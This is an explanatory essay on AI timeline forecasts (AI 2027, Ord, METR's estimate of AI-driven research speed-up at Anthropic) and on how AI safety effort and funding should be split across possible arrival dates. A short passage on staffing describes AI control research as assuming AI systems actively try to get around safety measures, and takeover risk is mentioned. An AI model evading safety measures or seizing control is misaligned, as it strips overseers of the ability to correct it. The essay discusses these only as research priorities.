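# Is AI Safety Work Overconcentrated on Early Arrival of Advanced AI?

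## AI timelines and how the expectation of AGI around 2027 formed

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. It includes technical research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend and work on the laws and institutions that govern them. Nobody in the field knows how soon advanced AI will arrive. A researcher who expects AI to outperform human experts within two years has reason to choose different projects from one who expects it to take twenty, and the foundations that fund the work face the same choice. Between 2024 and 2026, many people in AI safety came to treat 2027 as the year to plan around. Critics replied that this left too little money and too few people for work that would matter if advanced AI arrived later. The dispute is about how to divide effort under uncertainty, but it starts from forecasts that are easy to misread.

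### What a timeline is

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches some stated level of capability. In conversation, people reduce it to a single year ("my timeline is 2030"), which leaves out how likely they think earlier or later years are.

In forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the predicted level of capability matters as much as the year. AGI usually means AI that can match humans at most intellectual tasks, but writers set different thresholds. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. They plainly disagree, but some of the gap may come from the different milestones, since a company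 can build a very capable system years before such systems do every remote job.

The philosopher Toby Ord compared these two forecasts in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay. He plans around transformative AI, which he defines as AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. Most planners in this dispute use a narrower milestone, automated AI research, meaning AI systems doing the work of AI researchers without needing humans. They care about it because they expect a takeoff, a period of rapid growth in capability, to follow.

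Ord's main example is the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting early dates. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. His single most likely year (the mode) is 2028, and his median, the date by which he gives even odds of arrival, is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to somewhere past 2050.

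The mode is earlier than the median because the distribution is skewed to the right. AI cannot arrive in the past, so the early side of the curve is short and steep, while the late side can trail off for decades. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that his milestone arrives by then. Planning only for arrival by 2028 therefore ignores the other 73% of his probability.

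Ord also divides the same forecast by US presidential term. He gives 28% to the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to all later terms combined. The most likely year falls in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one. This is because the curve declines slowly after 2028, so the next term's four fairly likely years add up to more than the peak year and the less likely years before it. The "most likely time" therefore depends on the length of the period considered, and planning only for the most likely year or term ignores most of the forecast.

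Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038, an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, and about a one in five chance of arrival within five years. His milestone is AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. Kokotajlo uses a different milestone, so the eight-year gap between their medians is not purely a disagreement about speed. Under a distribution like Ord's, AI could transform the world in a few years but is more likely to take ten or twenty. Ord suspects that people who seem to disagree are often quoting different parts of the same distribution.

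He argues for such a wide range because well-informed people still disagree. Anyone with a narrow range has to assume that their peers rarely see the matter more clearly than they do. The strength of this argument depends on whether the forecasters are equally reliable, and their track records differ.

### How 2027 became the reference year

Company leaders were the first to encourage the expectation of AGI around 2027. A month after his January statement, Amodei again predicted that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly no later than 2030. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April 2025, opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, which meant by 2030. The scenario's title did more than the executives' predictions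 to establish 2027 as the expected date.

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate coding and then help the company develop superintelligence during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. By their count, almost a million people visited the site in the first weeks.

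When AI 2027 was published, 2027 was not the median forecast of either of the two authors whose year-by-year forecasts are on record. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026 by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, traces the history. Kokotajlo's median dropped to 2027 in December 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI, and was still 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. By publication his median was 2028, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was 2031. The team considered moving the story a year later but decided against it because the rewrite would have taken a lot of time and changed none of the implications. The scenario therefore kept 2027 as the mode, the single most likely year. A footnote explained the distinction at the time, and in November 2025 the team added a plainer note at the top of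 the page.

Few readers kept this in mind. When the group released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others reported that a leading expert had pushed back his predicted date of doom. They had compared the old mode with the new model's output. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of two years or more, but considerably less than the delay measured from the year in the title.

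### The forecasts move later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates so often that an accurate criticism can be out of date by the next quarter. Its revisions use three milestones. Automated Coder is the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the milestone in Ord's example.

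| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
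| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

Expected dates for AGI moved later through 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, especially in programming, but that by August progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. He measured progress using the time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with roughly 210 historically. Kokotajlo discussed this with Greenblatt that month and moved his own median to the end of 2029.

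Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their group's scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff they had placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put it about a year later.

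*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reversed direction and brought both Automated Coder medians forward by more than a year. New models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This lower requirement also moves the date earlier, but it is his personal judgement, whereas the doubling time is at least close to a measurement.

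By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had come to prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, which they explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). For the simplest version, Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2x, a gain of 1 over unaided work, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, which at five months each is about 21 months, or May 2028. His final median of November 2027 is earlier, mainly because the doublings get faster in the full model.

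The August forecasts also show the most extreme skew toward late dates. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They were on the same team and used the same model, yet their upper ends were forty years apart, compared with five months for their lower ends. The third author, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029 and an upper end of 2050. From August on, all three also made explicit that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a condition they had earlier left vague. Anyone who expects governments or companies to slow development would therefore have to push the dates back before using them.

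### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

The largest revision came in November 2026, mostly because of one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It examined whether Anthropic's own AI systems were speeding up the company's AI research. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data.

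METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure fell to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

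The 80% figure matters most for forecasting, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic was entitled to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR's team found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautioned that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that messier work may not have sped up to match. The researchers also did not find AI making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

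Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the clearest explanation of why a doubling would be alarming. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and did not see the redacted evidence. She reasons that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute is growing no faster than before, the whole acceleration must come from algorithms, which must be improving at perhaps 2 to 3 times their old rate. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need compute. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and after accounting for this Cotra estimates that labour is now sped up around 10 times. Anthropic staff informally reported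 about 12 times. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and it would be lower if labour counts for more than experiments.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 plus 80% of a 0.9-fold gain). Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they put 35 to 65% on Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. This was a large shift for Lifland, whose median date in August for automating coding alone had been January 2030.

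Their methods produced different dates. Extending the recent trend in the quality of AI systems' research judgement pointed to July or September 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report pointed to the middle of 2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, and a later date when also required to match the slower pace of the previous May. They wrote the post in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion. The update is probably strong evidence that early dates deserve more weight than they had in the summer, but weak evidence for any particular month.

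Other close observers revised their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that others were surprised, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Nine days later, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that some people had started treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

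### Was there ever a consensus?

Forecasts from outside this circle vary much more. Ord reproduces a survey in which Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers, in 2022 and again in 2023, when machines would do every task better and at lower cost than human workers. Individual answers varied widely. The combined forecast had an 80% interval from years to centuries, and the expected wait shrank by about 30% between the two rounds. A single task that remains hard for machines could delay this milestone, and AI could automate AI research long before it outperformed people at everything else. The second round also took place three years before METR reported.

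Forecasters outside the AI companies have also tended to expect progress later than it came. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July. Todd, who expects faster progress than most, had himself predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% in September. In a December 2024 survey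 of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

That record weakens the idea that all these forecasters are peers, which is part of Ord's case for a very broad distribution. But it doesn't settle the matter, because the misses Todd cites are mostly about benchmarks and revenue. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A milestone covering every task that human workers do partly resembles both kinds of question, so forecasters who expected slow progress may be less wrong about it than they were about mathematics.

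Whether there was ever a consensus on 2027 depends on who is counted. Company leaders agreed on "within five years", but of the three that *AI 2027* cites, only Amodei is on record in this report as giving 2027. Independent forecasters always differed widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as a human does, and Erdil's median was 2045. Even *AI 2027* did not reflect a median of 2027 shared by all its writers, and by the end of the year it was published their dates had moved later. People in AI safety did broadly believe that AGI was likely enough to arrive within a few years that they should plan for it, which is consistent with a median of 2030 or even 2038. The only group that can now be said to agree on 2027 reached that view in November 2026, and its forecast is for a milestone narrower than AGI and assumes that nobody slows down.

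## What overconcentration would mean

In January 2026 the moderators of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people in AI safety often argue about priorities, asked readers to choose a topic for a week of debate. One option in *Vote on our next debate week* was "EAs aren't giving enough weight to longer AI timelines". EAs are effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. A reader could have voted for that sentence while believing any of these:

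- Forecasts of advanced AI are too early.
- People put a larger share of their effort into early arrival than their own forecasts give it.
- People put a larger share of their effort into early arrival than they should, given their forecasts.
- Public talk about AI leans further towards early arrival than the work does.

AI safety work is overconcentrated on early arrival if it puts more effort into that scenario than the forecasts justify. Each of the other complaints could be true even if the field divided its effort well.

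One complaint is that people in AI safety expect advanced AI too early. An Epoch AI essay whose forecast matches Erdil's median of 2045 remarks that most people in the world would find even that date aggressive. If that forecast is right, many people in AI safety have planned around the wrong dates. Their forecasts would be mistaken, but they might still have divided their time sensibly given what they believed.

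People often combine a forecast of when AGI will arrive with a recommendation about what to work on. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* says in its summary that AGI is not very likely to come very soon, and that people should also work on worlds where it comes in 20 or 50 years. But the recommendation doesn't require that forecast. Someone can give late arrival only a 30% chance and still want people working on it, or give it 70% and find that enough people already are. Dylan Richardson, commenting that January on *Propose a debate topic*, thought the median forecast among effective altruists was fine and the problem was with particular organisations and individuals. One can agree with him and still object that too little work addresses arrival after the median date, which has half the probability.

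How much people talk about early dates is weak evidence of how much they work on them, because there can be good reasons to do more of the talking than the work. In the comments on the Forum's copy of Ord's Forethought essay, one reader complained that the *AI 2027* team should have set its scenario in a later year, closer to its own median forecasts. Another replied that a prominent forecaster might be right to warn of a serious risk that could come much sooner than people expect, even if the chance of that is below 50%.

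### Why effort should not simply match probability

A field that gives early arrival a 30% chance should not necessarily spend 30% of its effort there, because matching effort to probability is a poor rule even in simple cases. Suppose a light turns red 60% of the time and blue 40%, at random. Someone who always guesses red will be right 60% of the time, while someone who guesses red 60% of the time and blue 40% will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4).

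Always backing the likeliest outcome works for the light because the hundredth guess of "red" is worth as much as the first. But in safety research, the first ten people on a problem usually achieve more than the next ten, so it makes sense to spread people across problems. How far to spread them depends on how quickly the benefit of adding people falls, which the probabilities don't measure.

They also leave out leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if advanced AI arrives on a particular date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) treats leverage and probability as separate quantities and holds that a planner needs both. Early arrival might be quite likely but so hopeless that more effort would barely help, while late arrival might be just as likely but go well without any help. In both cases, effort allocated in proportion to probability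 would do little good.

A better standard is how much good the next unit of effort would do. Let *p* be the probability of a scenario, *L* the leverage of work in it, *x* the amount of effort it receives, and *f*(*x*) the progress that effort produces. The expected good from all the work is then the sum of *p* × *L* × *f*(*x*) over the scenarios. One more unit of effort in a scenario adds *p* × *L* × *f*′(*x*), which is the marginal value of effort there. The slope *f*′(*x*) is the extra progress from that unit.

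If the marginal value of effort is higher in the middle scenario than in the early one, moving a unit from early to middle does more good than harm. Each move makes the next one less worthwhile, because marginal returns fall in the scenario that gains effort and rise in the one that loses it. The division is best when *p* × *L* × *f*′(*x*) is equal across the scenarios, except that a scenario should get nothing if even its first unit would do less good than the last unit elsewhere. A field is overconcentrated on early arrival when its next unit of effort would do less good if spent on the early scenario than on some other one.

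Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied this reasoning to AI safety in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), long before the present dispute. He also gave a reason to treat *f* as logarithmic, which is that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to the nearest factor of ten. If the work needed is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Progress then grows with the logarithm of effort, and the value of one more researcher-year is proportional to 1/*x*.

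Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years, by 2035, with AI arriving in the 50 years after that, using the medians of his colleagues' rough estimates. By these estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival. Work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, since people could see more clearly what it would need. The later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these figures gives about 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much, even though that scenario was less likely.

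He then tried a model in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. In that model past effort is what matters, and his colleagues' median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much. The ratio became 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favoured late arrival by a factor of about 1.5. The inputs were also uncertain. Estimates of how much more work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and Cotton-Barratt warned that using a different person's guesses might reverse the result.

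He defined *x* as all the relevant work a problem will receive before people need the solution, including work nobody has started. If AI arrives in 2045, researchers will have had almost twenty more years to work on safety. This year's budget therefore makes late-arrival scenarios look more neglected than they will turn out to be. How much more depends on whether the work can wait.

### An example with three arrival dates

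Suppose, for illustration, that a field gives automated AI research a 30% chance of arriving early, a 40% chance of arriving in a middle period and a 30% chance of arriving late. If returns are logarithmic, *f*′(*x*) is 1/*x*. Marginal values are then equal when *p* × *L* / *x* is the same for all three periods, so the best share of effort for each period is proportional to its *p* × *L*.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
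|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Best share of effort if leverage is equal | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Best share if leverage is 3:2:1 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Supposed actual share | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Leverage that would justify the actual share | 7 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Good done by the next unit at 3:2:1 (early = 1) | 1 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

When effort has equal leverage in every scenario, the best division matches the probabilities, but only because the returns are logarithmic. If effort instead counts three times as much in the early scenario and twice as much in the middle one as it does in the late one, multiplying each probability by its leverage gives weights of 90, 80 and 30. The best shares are then 45%, 40% and 15%, so the early scenario's share is 1.5 times its 30% probability.

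Suppose the field splits its effort 70/20/10 across early, middle and late arrival. Dividing each share by the scenario's probability gives the leverage that would make this split correct, 7:1.5:1. Anyone who defends the split has to believe that a unit of effort does about seven times as much good if AI arrives early as if it arrives late, and nearly five times as much as if it arrives in between. If leverage is instead 3:2:1, the next unit does about three times as much good spent on the middle scenario as on the early one. Critics who speak only of "long timelines" could easily miss that more work would help most in the middle scenario, even though late arrival gets the smallest share of effort.

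The total loss is smaller than the threefold gap suggests, because the gap applies only to the next unit of effort and shrinks as effort moves between scenarios. With logarithmic returns, the 70/20/10 split does as much good as the best split would do with a budget about 13% smaller. That loss is still worth correcting in a field as small as AI safety, though a bad choice of projects within any one scenario could easily waste more.

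A 2026 post on the blog Multiplier does the same multiplication with actual guesses. It replaces the probability of arrival with the share of important decisions that people will make in each period, since some of those decisions come well after the milestone. The shares come from a conversation with Greenblatt, who put 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The post gives effort three times the normal weight before 2029 and a third of the normal weight after 2036. The weighted shares are about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the latest period goes from the largest share to the smallest. The author said the multipliers might be totally wrong, and wasn't sure that the field's actual division of effort was far from this result.

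### Where the simple rule breaks down

These answers depend heavily on the assumption that returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt warned about his own models. If returns fall more slowly, the best division is more lopsided. With returns that grow as the square root of effort, the best shares are proportional to the square of *p* × *L*, and leverage of 3:2:1 gives roughly 53/42/6. The 70/20/10 split becomes much easier to defend, since it needs leverage of only about 2.6:1.1:1. If returns didn't fall at all, all effort should go to early arrival, because its *p* × *L* is 90 and the next highest is 80. A critic who calls the field overconcentrated is therefore assuming something about how fast returns fall, usually without mentioning it.

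The rule also counts each unit of effort toward only one scenario, though many projects are useful in several. A test that detects deception in AI systems might help in both 2028 and 2040. Transfer is the degree to which work done for one arrival date stays useful if advanced AI arrives at a different time.

The conclusion can reverse if work aimed at early arrival also helps in the other scenarios. Suppose the split is still 70/20/10 and leverage is still 3:2:1, but early-arrival work is half as useful in the other two scenarios as in its own, while work aimed at those scenarios helps only in the one it targets. The middle scenario then has the equivalent of 55 units of effort instead of 20, and the late one has 45 instead of 10. The next unit of early-arrival work helps in all three scenarios and does about 1.6 times as much good as a unit aimed at the middle scenario. Greenblatt, commenting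 on Ord's Forethought essay, expects early-arrival work to transfer fairly well and work aimed at late arrival to transfer less well. If he is right, counting projects by target date will exaggerate the imbalance.

A harder complication is that *p* may not be fixed. In *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project recommends, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan involves slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

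Work towards such a delay does good by shifting probability from early to late arrival. If a campaign shifts one percentage point, it gains a hundredth of the difference in value between those two worlds, and *p* × *L* × *f*′(*x*) leaves that gain out. It's also unclear which scenario the campaign belongs to. It has to succeed before 2030, so it looks like early-arrival work, but the benefit comes in a world where AI arrives late. Each success also makes other work for that world more valuable, because late arrival becomes more likely.

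People's actions can also make advanced AI arrive sooner. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought essay doubted that acting on early dates does little harm if AI arrives late. In the commenter's view, Anthropic and others reason that AI could come soon, so they should be at the forefront to make it safe, and they then speed up its development. If so, expecting early arrival helps to cause it, and nobody can settle the probabilities before deciding how to divide the effort.

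### Hedging and betting

In his Forethought essay, Ord describes two ways of leaning towards early arrival. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would warrant, as insurance against AI coming while people are least prepared. Betting means staking most of one's resources on early arrival. Ord urges governments, civil society and academics to hedge more. He thinks professionals already working on AI risk hedge strongly, and he sees a danger that they have gone further and are betting. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is working on. He sees many more pleas for work aimed at very early dates than for work aimed at late ones, but pleas don't show how much work is being done on each.

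In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Toby Ord said that some of his friends and colleagues had gone "a little bit too overboard" on early dates, but that governments were making the bigger mistake by paying too little attention to them. He compared governments to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, even though they would take too long to help against an eruption this year.

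In the example with leverage of 3:2:1, spending 45% on a scenario with a 30% chance is a fully justified hedge. Spending 70% is a bet, but it would be correct if leverage were 7:1.5:1, so calling an allocation a bet doesn't show that it is a bad one. Ord's reason for hedging, that people will be least prepared if AI comes early, is mostly a reason to think leverage is higher in that case. Adding a further margin for insurance after including this in *L* would count it twice.

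A commenter on the Forum copy of the Forethought essay denied that the field hedges well, arguing that too much work goes into alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and too little into delaying advanced AI. The sooner advanced AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time. If so, the field could be spending a large share of its effort on early arrival and still be poorly protected against it.

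Ord's two judgements are also in more tension than he acknowledges. The *x* in the formula covers everybody's effort. Suppose governments and universities do as much relevant work as the safety community and divide it 10/40/50 between early, middle and late arrival. If the community divides its own work 70/20/10, the combined split is 40/30/30, which is still short of the 45% that should go to early arrival when leverage is 3:2:1. Taking the outsiders' work as given, the community's best split would be about 69/31/0. The more the rest of the world neglects early arrival, the more of their own work specialists can put into it before they overconcentrate. This holds only if the outsiders' work can substitute for the community's, and a ministry's ten-year plan for digital skills, for example, probably does nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

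### One person's choice

A single researcher is too small a part of the field to change *x* noticeably, so someone choosing a job would do more good by working entirely where they are most useful than by dividing their week 45/40/15. With the field at 70/20/10 and leverage at 3:2:1, a researcher who is equally good at everything would do the most good on the middle scenario, but one who is four times as productive on early-arrival work would do more good by staying with that. If every generalist moved to the middle scenario at once, too many people would be working on it, so generalists also need some idea of what the others are doing.

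This is close to what Ord recommends in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He wants governments and the safety community to make sure somebody is working on each plausible period, but he sees no need for each person to hedge against all of them. He thinks the mistake is to treat one date as certain and let everybody else make the same bet. Funders are in a different position because a large one can change *x* by itself. The best division may also differ between money and labour, since Forethought finds that the most favourable arrival date for a funder differs from that for a researcher who can start work today.

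Multiplier works through one such choice, a master's degree in public policy that takes all of 2027 and 2028 and makes its holder 40% more effective in each later year through 2036. Before any adjustment for leverage, starting work immediately captures Greenblatt's weights of 15, 25 and 20, for a total of 60. Taking the degree forgoes the 15 but multiplies the other 45 by 1.4, for a slightly higher total of 63. With the leverage-adjusted weights, starting immediately gives 44 + 24 + 19 = 87, while taking the degree gives 1.4 times 43, or about 60. On those weights, the degree would have to double the student's yearly impact to be worth taking.

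## Where the people and the money go

Ord couldn't tell whether people already working on AI risk were betting on early arrival, and it seems nobody has since published a count of staff or grants by assumed arrival date. Researchers have counted the field's staff by research area and its grants by funder, but not by when the work should become useful. Anyone testing for overconcentration has to assign those dates, and the result depends heavily on how they do it.

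### Staff by research area

McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. He searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website and put it in a single category. Adding up the technical organisations that were still active in 2025 gives these totals:

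| Research area | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 | 34% |
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 13% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Control and monitoring of models' written reasoning | 15 | 2% |
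| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 | 2% |
| Everything else | 33 | 5% |

Agent foundations is mathematical research into how goal-directed systems reason and choose. People in the field often consider such theory slow, and only about 12 of the 624 work on it. Evaluation groups have eight times as many staff and mostly test existing models.

The table's categories are too coarse to be good evidence that technical researchers have nearly abandoned late arrival. A third of the staff are in the miscellaneous group. McAleese classifies all 40 people listed at Anthropic as interpretability researchers. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Commenters reported both overcounting and undercounting. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work, while an academic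 said that many people work on safety at universities without calling it that.

The biggest uncertainty is how many people at AI companies to include. Arb Research's more detailed annual review of technical work, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), counts more than 500 people working "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means training a model, seeing how it behaves and adjusting the training. Most of them work in the teams that prepare models for release. McAleese lists only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, so he must have left out most of this group. Adding 500 people to his total would cut theory's share to about 1%. But it would also count ordinary product work as safety work, which nobody would expect a foundation to balance with grants for theory.

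Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each research area and left out policy and security. They labeled many areas by how hard a case the work is meant to handle (average, pessimistic or worst-case), which is a separate question from when AI will arrive. AI control, for example, is labeled worst-case because it assumes that AI systems are actively trying to get around safety measures. But it is also a natural choice for someone who expects transformative AI soon, because its purpose is to get useful work out of the earliest such systems.

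### What the largest funder does

The money is more concentrated than the people. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers from the summer of 2026, Coefficient Giving made $400 million in public AI safety grants in 2025. Coefficient, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gives mainly on behalf of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The bulletin's 2025 figures for all funders add up to about $550 million, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Coefficient's public grants alone are therefore roughly 70% of the total.

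The next largest sums were $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money. For 2026 the bulletin expects about $1 billion from Coefficient, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. Longview's figure is a doubling of what it had moved by June. Because all three figures are forecasts, it would be a mistake to add them to money that funders have already spent.

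Coefficient is so large that its view of when AI will arrive affects the whole field. Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel* page describes its AI Short Timelines Special Projects team, which looks for initiatives that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. The team was still growing in May 2026, when it took on a chief of staff, according to Coefficient Giving's *Moritz von Knebel* page. Its closest counterpart may be the team that Zabel ran from 2018 to 2024, which builds the field's capacity by bringing in and training people. The pages show that Coefficient takes early arrival seriously enough to staff it separately, but neither gives a budget.

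The clearest testimony comes from Luke Muehlhauser, a Coefficient grantmaker, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026). He wrote in May 2026 that "as our AI timelines shorten", his colleagues had shifted towards creating new grantees by identifying a gap, finding someone to found an organisation to fill it, and helping it start quickly. To free up staff, they closed a request for proposals (an open invitation to apply for money), probably the AI governance one that closed on 25 January. Coefficient said in its notice, reproduced by Granted AI, that it was moving staff from that request to finding critical gaps itself, and that it expected its total giving to AI governance to keep growing.

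Expected arrival dates have changed how Coefficient, the largest funder, works, but it is less clear whether they have changed which arrival dates its grants would help with. Ord's Forethought essay lists founding an organisation among the activities that can take years to produce results, and Coefficient responded to earlier expected dates by founding more organisations. The projects Muehlhauser wanted included a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialised outside auditors and technology for verifying agreements. A scorecard could be useful within months, while verification technology might matter most under a treaty that governments haven't yet begun to negotiate.

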